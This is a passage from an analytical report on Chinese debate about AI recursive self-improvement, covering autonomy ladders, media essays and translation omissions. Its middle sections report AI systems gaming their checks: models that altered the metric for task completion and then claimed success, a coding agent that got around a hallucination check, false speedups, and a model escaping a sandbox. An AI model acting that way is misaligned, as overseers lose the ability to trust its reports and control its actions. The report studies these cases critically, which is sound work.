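| L1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Engineers prescribe extra database exercises, and the model writes and runs the training code |
| L2 | Finds its weak spots and chooses how to fix them | The model notices its database errors and chooses between more training and a new tool |
| L3 | Decides what experience it needs next | It works out which queries to practise, then writes or collects them |
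| L4 | Turns feedback from use into lasting changes | After release, it learns from customers' failed queries and keeps the corrections |
| L5 | Redesigns the improvement process | It rewrites its procedure for finding and testing fixes, and its successor inherits the new procedure |

The preprint places 491 existing papers on this ladder, with 75.4% at L1 and L2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at L5. The L5 share shows how often researchers have let a system alter its own improvement process, but it is little evidence of whether the alterations helped. The preprint still describes sustained gains across successive generations of models as an open problem.

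A later roadmap, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), explains why such gains are hard to demonstrate. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, keeps an archive of alternative versions from which it can build new ones. But a system can do this while its rules for searching and for accepting new versions stay the same, so later versions may solve more tasks without being any better at producing successors. To show that the improvement process had itself improved, researchers would need to run the old and new processes from the same starting agent, with equal budgets, and compare the successors they produce.

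Even at L5, the preprint's safety provisions let people set objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto a release. These powers would matter a great deal if a company under competitive pressure was willing to use them and its staff still understood what they were approving.

The ladder measures who directs the work, while American companies' safety rules focus more on speed and scale. The Rundown AI compares the ladder with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which places fully automated AI research at a "Critical" threshold. At that threshold, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has defined suitable safeguards. One indicator of this threshold is that improvements between model generations take a fifth as long as in 2024, so a year's progress would take about ten weeks.

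The two measures can differ widely. An L5 system that redesigned itself slowly on a small budget might be harmless. An L1 system, for which people still design every upgrade, could carry out those upgrades so fast that a company's safety reviewers fell behind.

### Classifying a real system

ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, looks for better ways to build AI by running experiments and using the results to choose the next ones. According to New Atlas, Xu Weixian, one of its researchers, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the team had put "a large amount of human prior experience" into the system and that people always propose each experiment's purpose and core ideas.

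ASI-Evolve fits L2 at least roughly, and better than it fits the other levels. It is above L1 because it explores possible solutions instead of carrying out a finished design, but below L3 because people decide what the research is for and supply much of the knowledge behind it. Xu also doesn't describe it learning from customers after release (L4) or rewriting its own method of search (L5). By Wang Lingyi's definition, though, ASI-Evolve is self-improving only if its discoveries go back into the system that made them.

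R-Zero, from researchers at Tencent, is harder to classify. It resembles L3 in creating its own training material, with one copy of a model writing questions and another answering them, but people designed the rules for rewarding both copies. The system also has no answer key, so it treats the answer it gives most often as correct, and these labels deteriorate, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), an essay from the WeChat account Capybara in Silicon Valley. A system that writes its own questions can therefore still learn wrong answers.

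Readers also need to check which scale a level belongs to, because *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has a separate scale for robots. It runs from L0 to L5, and its top level requires an independent evaluator to verify the recursive gain. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) applies that scale to a simulated robot whose language model may change only the text it reads. The robot's improvements carried over to other tasks, which met the requirement for L3. At L4, the system changed its own method of improvement once, but repeated runs did not settle whether the new method was better.

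It also failed L5 on safety. The robot touched the table in two test episodes with instructions from the new method, but never with those from the original. The researchers had ruled this out in advance. Two episodes are few, but a scale that measures only how much the AI directs would not have captured the problem.

AIDE², from the start-up Weco, spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and produced a version that beat one engineers had tuned for two years, yet Weco claims only "Level 1" for it. In *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?"), Zhao Zhimin of the Chinese developer community Datawhale notes that the run produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on unfamiliar tasks. Nobody has shown that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement, a step Zhao calls "ignition" (点火).

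Wang Lingyi's survey, which covers the period to 21 November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion and puts most of the evidence at L2, with some at L3. Its strongest example is Self-Rewriting, a real but so far narrow self-improvement loop in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. The model gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and improved for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models either did not improve or got worse.

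### Ma Xingjun and the altered yardstick

Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, told The Paper in September 2026 (*当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, "When AI starts upgrading itself, how can humans hold the steering wheel?") that models in his recursive self-improvement experiments had sometimes changed the metric for deciding whether a task was finished instead of doing the task. "It will tell you the task is finished," he said, but his team found the altered metric when they checked.

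Ma gave no figures, so we can't tell how often this happened. But other developers have run into similar problems. Capybara in Silicon Valley reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check for hallucinations and that AIDE² produced false speedups. The essay recommends hidden tests and private scoring, which work better than telling the system not to cheat. Zhao likewise wants the system to have no control over its evaluator or permissions.

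Ma's observation raises a problem for L5. As 爱范儿 explains that level, the AI can change the methods used in later research to search for ideas, organise work and evaluate results. According to the preprint, people can still protect evaluations, so there are presumably two sets of tests, one that the AI may revise and one that it may not. If a developer failed to separate them, a system could reach a higher level by making its own tests easier.

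People may struggle to catch this by reading the work. Ma said that once code and reports become too long to review, people can only ask an AI about them and cannot easily tell whether to trust its answer. Automated checking is also expensive. In one study Wang Lingyi cites, verification accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of the improvement loop.

Ma's team is working on what it calls "safe RSI" (安全递归自我改进). Much of the earlier safety work trained models on examples of acceptable and unacceptable content, which Ma considers inadequate for agents whose goals may change as they develop. He wants developers to build limits into the goals and rewards that guide a model's evolution from the start of training. Developers now often train a model first, then look for faults and add data to correct them. He also sees a business reason for the change, because a week of computing is wasted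 if the model spends it learning to be lazy.

The team studies the occasional cases in which agents escape so that it can design better recursive self-improvement (RSI) systems. Ma said that researchers usually solve 9,999 cases in 10,000, and that the remaining one appears only in unusual conditions but may do serious harm. Looking for that case is expensive and may not be profitable. Companies therefore have a reason to fix common failures, which can waste a week of computing, but much less reason to look for the rare one.

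Ma told The Paper that AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of AI doom is somewhat exaggerated, though he thinks the worries show that safety must advance along with capability. Without clear limits, he said, AI could evolve into powerful agents that people cannot effectively restrain. Calling AI a tool does little to answer the worry, because the systems that rewrote his metrics were also tools. His findings show that a system can defeat its developers' intentions in a laboratory, where his team could still go back and check, but they don't establish that extinction is likely.

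Other researchers at Chinese institutions have treated automated AI research as a hazard in its own right. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI might automate much of its own research in the near future and proposes minimum safeguards. Its contributors include scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Fudan, among them Pan Xudong, who worked on the self-replication experiment. A year and a half later, Shanghai AI Laboratory staff also contributed to the preprint that maps a route to RSI. Large laboratories often employ both researchers who pursue RSI and researchers who treat it as a hazard, and neither paper states the laboratory's policy.

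### Eric Xu on being too far behind

According to a Reuters report cited by Thorbecke, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to encounter the "type of risk" that worries American companies. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", but acknowledged a need for balance.

Developers can see some dangers without having the world's best model. Ma's team saw an agent cheat on a test, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a sandbox. Xu may still be right that other dangers appear only at the frontier, but his remark is a poor argument for going faster, because a company that waits until it can feel a risk has less time to prepare for it. Huawei sells AI chips and would profit from a faster pace.

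### AGI but not superintelligence?

Several Chinese companies name AGI as a goal, though saying that Chinese laboratories take AGI seriously but not superintelligence oversimplifies their views of both. Zhang's physical loop is a plan for reaching AGI, and MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, says AGI must be able to handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged that his company had bet on mathematics and code, multimodal systems, and natural language as three routes to AGI. The government now also uses 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring routes to 通用人工智能 and separately for developing 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), so the first term can hardly mean the second.

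Other Chinese technology leaders are much less interested. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China uses AI to solve practical development problems, while the US pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions. According to Qian, many AI governance researchers in China still believe that DeepSeek, and perhaps Zhipu, are the only labs really pursuing AGI.

Alibaba is a counterexample to the second half of this claim. At the company's Apsara conference in September 2025, Wu called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal, to be reached through AI that improves itself. Wu gave this keynote as chief executive at a sales event, and Alibaba would gain from the enormous demand for computing that his vision implied. American executives have similar incentives when they talk about superintelligence, but few observers conclude that they are insincere.

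Wu and Zhang present AI self-improvement as a route to greater ability and say little about losing control of the process. The more specific warnings come from researchers such as Ma and Pan, who do not run the companies building the largest models.

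## What do Chinese media, social platforms and the public make of it?

Chinese commercial media covered recursive self-improvement (RSI) widely in 2026, and three essays reached very different conclusions. A July essay proposes rules for RSI, a September one treats the warnings about it as a business, and a December one argues that physical and economic limits are obstacles to an intelligence explosion. All three writers accept that AI already does part of the work of building AI. On social platforms, the best-documented reaction was anger at Anthropic, which some readers see as a hostile company using safety to protect its lead.

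### A plan to break the loop

The business newspaper *Economic Observer* published *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts making itself") on its WeChat commentary account, and Huxiu carried it on 15 July. The unnamed columnist divides full recursive self-improvement (RSI) into five steps. In the first four, an AI system finds its own weaknesses, proposes new algorithms or training methods, carries out the changes, and independently judges whether the new version is better and safe. In the fifth, the new version repeats these steps with less human help.

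By this standard, nobody had achieved full RSI. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms, but people set the scoring function in advance. Meta's HyperAgents rewrites agent programs without retraining the underlying model.

The columnist doesn't assume that full RSI would lead to an explosion, and borrows a ratio from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = optimisation effort ÷ resistance to improvement

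A more capable system adds to the effort to improve AI, but further progress also gets harder as developers use up the easy improvements and run short of data, chips and electricity.

The columnist calls human extinction a "distant worry" (远虑) that nobody can completely rule out, and gives more space to "near worries" (近忧). When a hacking program fails to break into a system today, the hackers have to upgrade the program themselves before trying again, but a self-improving program could adjust after every failed attack. A military system might strengthen its defences and look for its rivals' weak points even if nobody had given it a target, because it predicted that it would have rivals.

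The essay's best argument responds to Yann LeCun's comparison of AI safety to aviation safety, which engineers improved gradually. The columnist likens that approach to raising a dam a little each time the water rises, which works only if the water rises slowly and people notice. With RSI, dangers could arrive faster, and automation could leave people less able to spot them.

OpenAI and Anthropic want regulators to focus mainly on a model's capabilities and on catastrophic risk. The columnist would instead use a five-tier system to regulate the improvement loop.

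| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Run in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes structures | Restricted resources and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audit |
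| 5 | Full RSI | No unsupervised development, in principle; international evaluation of every experiment |

The tiers would come with four "gates" (闸门). A capability gate would limit what a system may change in itself and what original research it may do, and a resource gate would control its access to key resources. An evaluation gate would split up the steps so that no system could complete the loop alone. A deployment gate would require human approval for every major change. Companies would also have to keep tamper-proof logs, report anomalies, give outside bodies real access to their models, name the people responsible and carry liability insurance to match the tier.

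The evaluation gate would make it much harder for a system to change the standard it is judged by, as Ma Xingjun's models did. The plan would also cover work inside a laboratory before release, where Chinese rules are now limited.

The boundaries between tiers are a weakness of the plan. Anthropic would probably be in tier 4 if regulators counted lines of code, most of which Claude writes, but not if they counted the share of research and development that Claude leads. Tier 2 may also be too lenient. AlphaEvolve has a fixed goal, so the plan would require only isolation and logs, yet Google has used it to speed up AI training. Enforcing the tiers is even harder than defining them. The columnist points out that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. It discourages countries too, yet the plan provides for international evaluation only at tier 5.

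### The "panic business"

By September the tone had changed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Chinese outlets reported this quickly and mostly without slant. 爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher's resignation floods the internet; seven AI experts warn in four days that AI may wipe out humanity?") listed similar statements by six other current or former insiders. Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report on the warnings, including the researchers' qualification that the danger was not imminent. Cowhig (2026) translated the report into English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

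On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Three days later 爱范儿 published a long article on its APPSO account asking whether RSI was the way to superintelligence or a carefully packaged "panic business" (恐慌生意). The writer did not dismiss the technology, and reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. In an Anthropic experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It brought that version close to the finished model's alignment scores in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples.

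The writer suspects that large AI companies benefit from both safety rules and warnings about dangerous AI. Amodei wanted outside assessors stationed inside frontier laboratories, with nearly the same access as staff. Large companies with safety teams and closed data centres can afford this, but open-source developers and small firms cannot, so the rules would keep rivals out. The large companies also help decide which capabilities count as dangerous, then argue that the world needs stronger, well-aligned AI to defend it against dangerous AI. This lets them ask for more chips, electricity and capital as the threat gets worse.

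Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the choice between safety and innovation, and the writer explains that limits on training or data centres would hurt chip sales first. The market reaction fits this explanation. According to 字母榜's *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* (2026) ("'I hope that the person who revolutionises me is myself': a DeepSeek engineer embraces the fear of AI acceleration"), a major American chip share index fell 5.86% on 15 September because of the slowdown talk. Nvidia lost about $177 billion in value, while shares in some cybersecurity companies rose by more than 10%.

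The argument about compliance costs is partly right, since safety rules in many industries have favoured large firms, but how much harm such rules do depends on their design. A rule that covered only the most expensive training runs would cost a small start-up nothing, but it might well affect a company such as DeepSeek, which works near the frontier with fewer resources.

The article is much weaker as a reason to disbelieve the warnings, because a company can profit from saying something true. Coxon is also a poor example of someone selling panic. He left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, and said this removed any motive to talk up the company's value. 爱范儿 itself had reported this five days earlier. A more careful version of the argument would separate the staff, who gave up money or risked their careers, from executives who took up the warnings afterwards.

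字母榜 (Zimubang), another technology account, shifted its position even further in the same week. On 10 September, 字母榜's *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (2026) ("Will AI kill all of humanity within ten years?") took Coxon seriously because he had worked on making models stronger rather than on safety. It compared him to someone whose job was to press the accelerator deciding it was time to brake. Six days later, 字母榜 described "we must slow down" as public relations aimed at regulators and the public. Commercial accounts need a fresh angle on each day's news, so neither article is good evidence of a settled opinion, even 字母榜's own.

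### Three barriers to an explosion

The third essay, *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) ("AI has started 'improving itself'. Are we really finished?"), comes from the WeChat account 无限研究所 ("Infinite Research Institute"). Huxiu published it on 7 December. It responds to two events. On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind said that Google had got RSI working internally. The next day Amodei proposed a legal cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one.

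The writer begins with DeepMind's figures. By September AI was responsible for 91.3% of its code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person had given instructions fewer than three times. The writer concludes that people still had to set directions, make corrections or rewrite core parts in the other 88.1%. The figures don't quite show this, because a request falls into that 88.1% whether a person answered three small questions or rewrote the whole program. They also cover only one point in time, and the fully autonomous share might be growing.

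The first barrier is delay. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, says that the parts of a process nobody can speed up limit the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The essay's example is a video game in which a player performs a five-second move and then waits five seconds before the next. Even if the move took no time, the player could act only twice as often. In AI, large training runs take months, and new chips and data centres take years. The writer cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that such delays would still hold back overall progress even if algorithm design and coding became 1,000 times faster.

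This is a good argument against unlimited speed, but the limit may be high. If only a tenth of the process were fixed, the maximum speed-up would be tenfold, and ten years of progress would take one. Regulators would struggle with that pace too. Better algorithms could also shrink the fixed share by reducing the number of long training runs a company needs.

The second barrier is diminishing returns. The writer cites work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and colleagues, who found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, came to require over 18 times as many researchers. If problems get harder faster than machines get smarter, progress follows an S-shaped curve and levels off.

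However, the curve's shape doesn't determine its height, so progress could level off just below human ability or far above it. Jones's figure also counts human researchers, who take decades to raise and train. A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, so the second barrier depends partly on the first.

The third barrier, verification, is the strongest. AI can improve quickly at Go, programming and mathematics because a computer can check the results. It has no such check for choosing a new scientific direction or resolving a conflict between human values. If developers use a simpler score instead, the system may learn to exploit it. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the AI learned to keep circling to collect bonus items, even when the boat caught fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

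Chinese researchers have found the same problem in self-improvement loops, as Ma's altered metric shows. But the third barrier is less reassuring than the first two, because a system that learns to pass its tests without doing what people want may improve more slowly but is also harder to control. The writer uses the boat only as evidence that an explosion is far away.

The rest of the essay moves from engineering to culture. The writer describes human civilisation as a slow RSI system tens of thousands of years old, because people store what they learn and build on it even though their brains have not grown. The writer also borrows a comparison from the science-fiction author Ted Chiang, who likens superintelligence to profit-seeking corporations that no one can stop. The writer then accuses Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman of preaching a "Messiah" to investors and a "Lucifer" to Congress.

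The essay concludes that if no "silicon god" is coming, both stories are only the talk of interested parties. That doesn't follow, because a far less powerful system could still escape its developers' control and do serious damage.

### Liu Shengyu's farewell to his craft

The most-discussed Chinese text of September was 我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天 ("I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday"), which the engineer Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) posted on his personal WeChat account on 14 September. Liu, a recent Peking University graduate, writes kernels for DeepSeek's models and had just delivered the main attention kernel for DeepSeek V4.1.

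Liu wrote that a year earlier AI could only look things up for him, read code and find bugs. Now it could read the low-level code that runs on a chip, measure where each instruction stalled and optimise a kernel on its own. He expected it to match or surpass him within six months to a year. In *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏* ("A core DeepSeek engineer's essay floods the internet"), Long points out that the better Liu's kernels are, the faster DeepSeek can train and run new models, and the sooner those models will replace him. Liu also wondered whether AI would be capable of self-evolution (自我进化) in one to three years.

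This is a worker's view of the improvement loop while people are still part of it. Liu said he did not stop because, if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would develop anyway and end his career in the same way, so he had to join a "cruel arms race". He expected to change jobs rather than become unemployed, and to work as a "mecha pilot" (机甲驾驶员) who directs AI agents. He compared himself to a skilled knitter who enjoys working by the window in the rain until someone invents a faster machine.

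Most of the argument that followed was about a few sentences near the end. Liu wrote that society might move towards communism, with much higher living standards for everyone, or towards the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control the best technology. He thought everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI and did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it. He added that, "to put it dramatically", Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably considered it a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

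The post got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and topped Zhihu's hot list. The Korean outlet iNews24 attributes its spread to the passage on Anthropic. The timing must have helped too, since Amodei had called for a slowdown two days earlier and Chinese readers could treat Liu's post as a reply. The post also had broader appeal, because many people who know nothing about kernels have a skill they enjoy and fear losing.

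Liu was unhappy with the response. On the evening of 15 September he wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to the time when he wrote kernels by hand, according to *“不希望Anthropic掌握最先进的人工智能”，DeepSeek工程师回应爆火长文* ("'I don't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI': DeepSeek engineer responds to viral essay") (Lai, 2026). He called the last part rambling (碎碎念) and said the views were his own, not his company's. In his follow-up, he imagines that programming may one day survive as a pastime, as javelin throwing did after people stopped hunting with spears.

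字母榜 nonetheless presented the post as an attack on the American "slowdown consensus". In its account, slowing down protects the leaders and is suicide for those catching up. The passages of Liu's post that other outlets quote do not go that far. In them, Liu says that he cannot stop the race by stopping alone, but he does not reject a joint effort to stop it.

字母榜 calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The usual solution is an agreement that both sides can verify. If the comparison is right, it supports a verified slowdown by both the United States and China, and is an argument only against either country slowing down alone.

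### Why Anthropic?

Chinese technologists already disliked Anthropic's position on China before the RSI debate began. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reports that many engineers in private WeChat groups thought Amodei's earlier comments on DeepSeek were partly right but left out inconvenient facts. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year, citing Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation", according to asiabits' *Chinese AI Star Leaves Anthropic Over China Rhetoric*.

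Relations worsened in 2026, when Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports two common Chinese replies. One was that Anthropic had itself trained on internet data without permission. 36Kr added that the accusation was a lobbying document, timed to help Anthropic in negotiations with the Pentagon. The other reply concerned privacy, because Anthropic said it could trace suspicious queries to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories. A column on the news site Guancha called this the best advertisement yet for open-source AI, which people can run on their own machines.

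In May Anthropic published a policy paper that advised Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and writes the rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objected that Anthropic should have argued for cooperation.

The essay on RSI appeared three weeks later. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) stresses that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days before, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. It says that Anthropic called on laboratories to slow down or pause, while the *Economic Observer* describes a more limited request for a coordinated and verifiable way to do so. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger if Fudan's account is right, because a company that asks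 only for a way to pause can consistently keep developing its models until one exists.

Much of the suspicion comes from the order of events. Within a month, a Chinese reader could learn that Anthropic wanted to keep China one to two years behind, and then that it wanted everyone to be able to stop. To that reader, a pause at that point looks like a way of keeping the lead. Anthropic may believe in both policies, and the two are compatible if one thinks that democracies should control a dangerous technology.

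Irene Zhang found that Amodei's belief that democracies must stay ahead in AI is hard to explain in China. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, she described his reasoning to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. Amodei thinks that democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI may multiply national power. The attendee was baffled and asked whether that was really all. In Zhang's view, political analysts in Beijing look for commercial interests or a coordinated anti-China plan and miss how sincerely Americans hold such convictions. Chinese technologists, who used to think they shared a culture with their American colleagues, are now furious.

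The hostility is not universal or permanent. In January, the WeChat account AI Era respectfully summarized an Amodei essay on AI risk, AI Frontiers reported. Distrust of Anthropic also doesn't settle whether its engineers are right about RSI. If they are, the danger is the same whatever they think of China.

### What the platform replies can show

According to Irene Zhang, responses to Liu's post were overwhelmingly supportive, both under the post itself and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu. Readers praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" and dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or "barely human".

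These readers are far from representative of the Chinese public. China's technology workers gather on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, and people who comment on a DeepSeek engineer's account are likely to admire DeepSeek already. Attention from critics counts toward a place on the hot list as much as attention from supporters. The replies are also weak evidence of opinion on Weibo or Bilibili, which have broader audiences.

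Another limit is that most people were discussing jobs, openness and an American company, so a supportive reply may express no view on whether AI could escape human control. Someone could agree with everything said about Anthropic and still fear an intelligence explosion, especially one under Anthropic's control. Liu's comparison even works only if advanced AI is extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

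Censorship affected the discussion too, though less than some readers thought. Liu broke off his description of communism with a joke that it might not pass review. He later complained that people had built a story about suppressed speech from those few words. The post was still online on 18 September, and state-owned Yicai had covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it.

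### Optimism in the surveys

Opinion surveys reach people who don't post online, but they mostly ask about AI in general. In a 2024 survey, students at elite Chinese universities were more optimistic about AI's benefits than worried about its risks, and ranked AI low among possible threats to human existence. Many of China's future engineers and officials will come from this group, but these students are young, highly educated and likely to gain from AI. The survey also predates the accidents and warnings of 2026.

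Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A regional pattern can hide large differences between countries. Someone may also be nervous about losing a job to AI without having thought about extinction.

People who give such answers may still take extreme risk seriously. Suppose a student thinks AI has a 95% chance of making life better and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The student can honestly tell a pollster that AI will probably do more good than harm and still find the risk unacceptable, just as nobody would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. 字母榜 told its Chinese readers about a more extreme case, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% but still leads alignment science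 at Anthropic, a company that builds AI.

Ranking questions have a similar problem. A person can rank nuclear war and pandemics above AI without saying how likely any of them is. To measure concern about loss of control, a pollster would have to ask how likely people think it is and what they would give up to prevent it.

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that "enthusiasm" is a misleading name for the Chinese response to AI. In this account, repeated upheavals have taught Chinese society that only one response to disruption is permissible, and worried Americans who think they are watching a rival may be seeing people like themselves. A person who rushes to learn the new tools may be excited or afraid of being left behind, and would probably give a pollster the same answer either way.

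This description fits Liu better than "optimist" or "pessimist" does. He said he was optimistic about AI's future capabilities and fairly optimistic about his own place in society, but pessimistic about whether people would still be able to concentrate on doing one thing well. He also wrote that humans have never hesitated to destroy themselves. He kept using AI agents to write kernels because, if someone had to make his old job obsolete, he wanted to do it himself.

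## What changes when English-language AI warnings are put into Chinese?

Many Chinese readers know the warnings of Dario Amodei or Geoffrey Hinton only through a Chinese summary, a partial translation or a headline. These versions usually keep the warning about AI and sometimes make it more dramatic. They often leave out what the author wrote about China, and some also omit a condition, a date or the name of the person who made a claim.

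### Four essays and 61 Chinese sources

The best figures on what Chinese versions leave out come from an article in AI Frontiers. Its author, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gathered 61 mainland media sources that discussed four essays predicting superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US–China competition |
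|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The US should keep its lead through an AI "Manhattan Project" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
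| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Some of this attention was not about AI risk. "Situational Awareness", for example, had a second wave of coverage a year after publication because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.

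The study classed 85% of the sources, about 52, as neutral, meaning that the writer took no position on the essay. A neutral summary can still be incomplete, and only 43% of the sources, about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Sources on Amodei's essay mentioned it less often than the others did. If each source covered one essay, a little over half of those on the other three mentioned it. A short summary of "AI 2027" can hardly leave out the race, because it drives the plot, but Amodei discusses several risks and a summary can skip one of them.

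AI Frontiers does not give the search terms or the rules for classifying sources, and does not mention a second person checking the classifications. A few mistakes would not close the gap between 60% and 18%, but the 85% depends more on one person's judgement. Posts that censors or authors had already deleted would be missing. The study also has no figures for English-language summaries of Amodei's essay, which presumably leave things out too, so we can't tell how much of the omission is specific to China. It came out in May 2026, before the summer's accidents and the September dispute over a slowdown.

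### What goes missing

Some writers made Amodei's text vaguer. The technology account 硅星GenAI wrote about misuse of AI "for seizing power" without naming the Chinese government, which Amodei had named. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". Vaguer wording is harder to detect than a cut because the sentence is still complete and a reader could easily think it refers to Washington.

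The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete translation of the same essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. The translation kept Amodei's general discussion of authoritarian misuse, so its readers would learn that he fears AI-enabled dictatorship but not which government worries him most.

AI Era's article on "AI 2027" removed China from the scenario's timeline. AI Frontiers cites an earlier study of this article and eight other Chinese responses, most of them from the first days after the scenario appeared in April 2025. AI Era published its article within a day, and Sina Finance and The Paper then carried it. Its timeline goes from AI automating programming in early 2026 to AI replacing some jobs in late 2026, and omits the stage between them in which China begins to take AGI seriously. The article also leaves out DeepCent,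 the scenario's fictional Chinese company.

Writers with small audiences were often bolder. One blogger called the scenario science fiction and then retold it faithfully, including the theft of an American model and a reference to Taiwan. The post had only 24 views two weeks later. Another blogger discussed the race at length but lightly disguised China as 东大 ("East Big"). A third, on Tencent News, kept the line about China's awakening and joked that it had happened ahead of schedule.

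Several of the nine responses described "AI 2027", which has 71 pages, as 76 pages long, a figure that AI Era put in its headline. The shared mistake suggests that writers copied from one another, so one editor's cut can spread to many articles. Counting articles, as both studies do, will then overstate how many people independently decided to leave China out.

### Self-censorship or readers' tastes?

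The earlier study argues that the writers probably made the cuts themselves, to avoid losing their accounts or worse. Its evidence is that the censors had not blocked the original, even though the scenario includes a coup against the Party and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers. AI Frontiers also describes individual choices as more likely than state instructions, but suggests that editors may think their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. That would help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" got only six articles.

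Readers' tastes can explain why a short summary leaves out China, but not why the Wall Street News translation kept almost all of a long essay and dropped one paragraph. A cut that small would do little to keep readers from getting bored. The headhunting firm's substitution saved no space either. Chinese readers were clearly interested in the geopolitics of "AI 2027". A Zhihu thread on it had more than 155,000 views within weeks, and many of the comments were complaints about its portrayal of China.

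However, not every gap is censorship. A Bilibili user posted 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The clip consists of the first four sections in their original order and lacks those on the race with China and on misalignment. The earlier study suggests that the uploader may have preferred to avoid such topics, but stopping early would have produced the same clip. Chinese technology accounts also discuss misalignment freely.

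Self-censorship is therefore the best explanation for the missing statements about the Party, but a weaker one for the missing references to US–China competition, which Chinese media cover every day. Some outlets may have received official instructions, but a single order to all of them is unlikely, since 60% of the sources on "AI 2027" kept the references to competition.

### Hinton's "one or two years"

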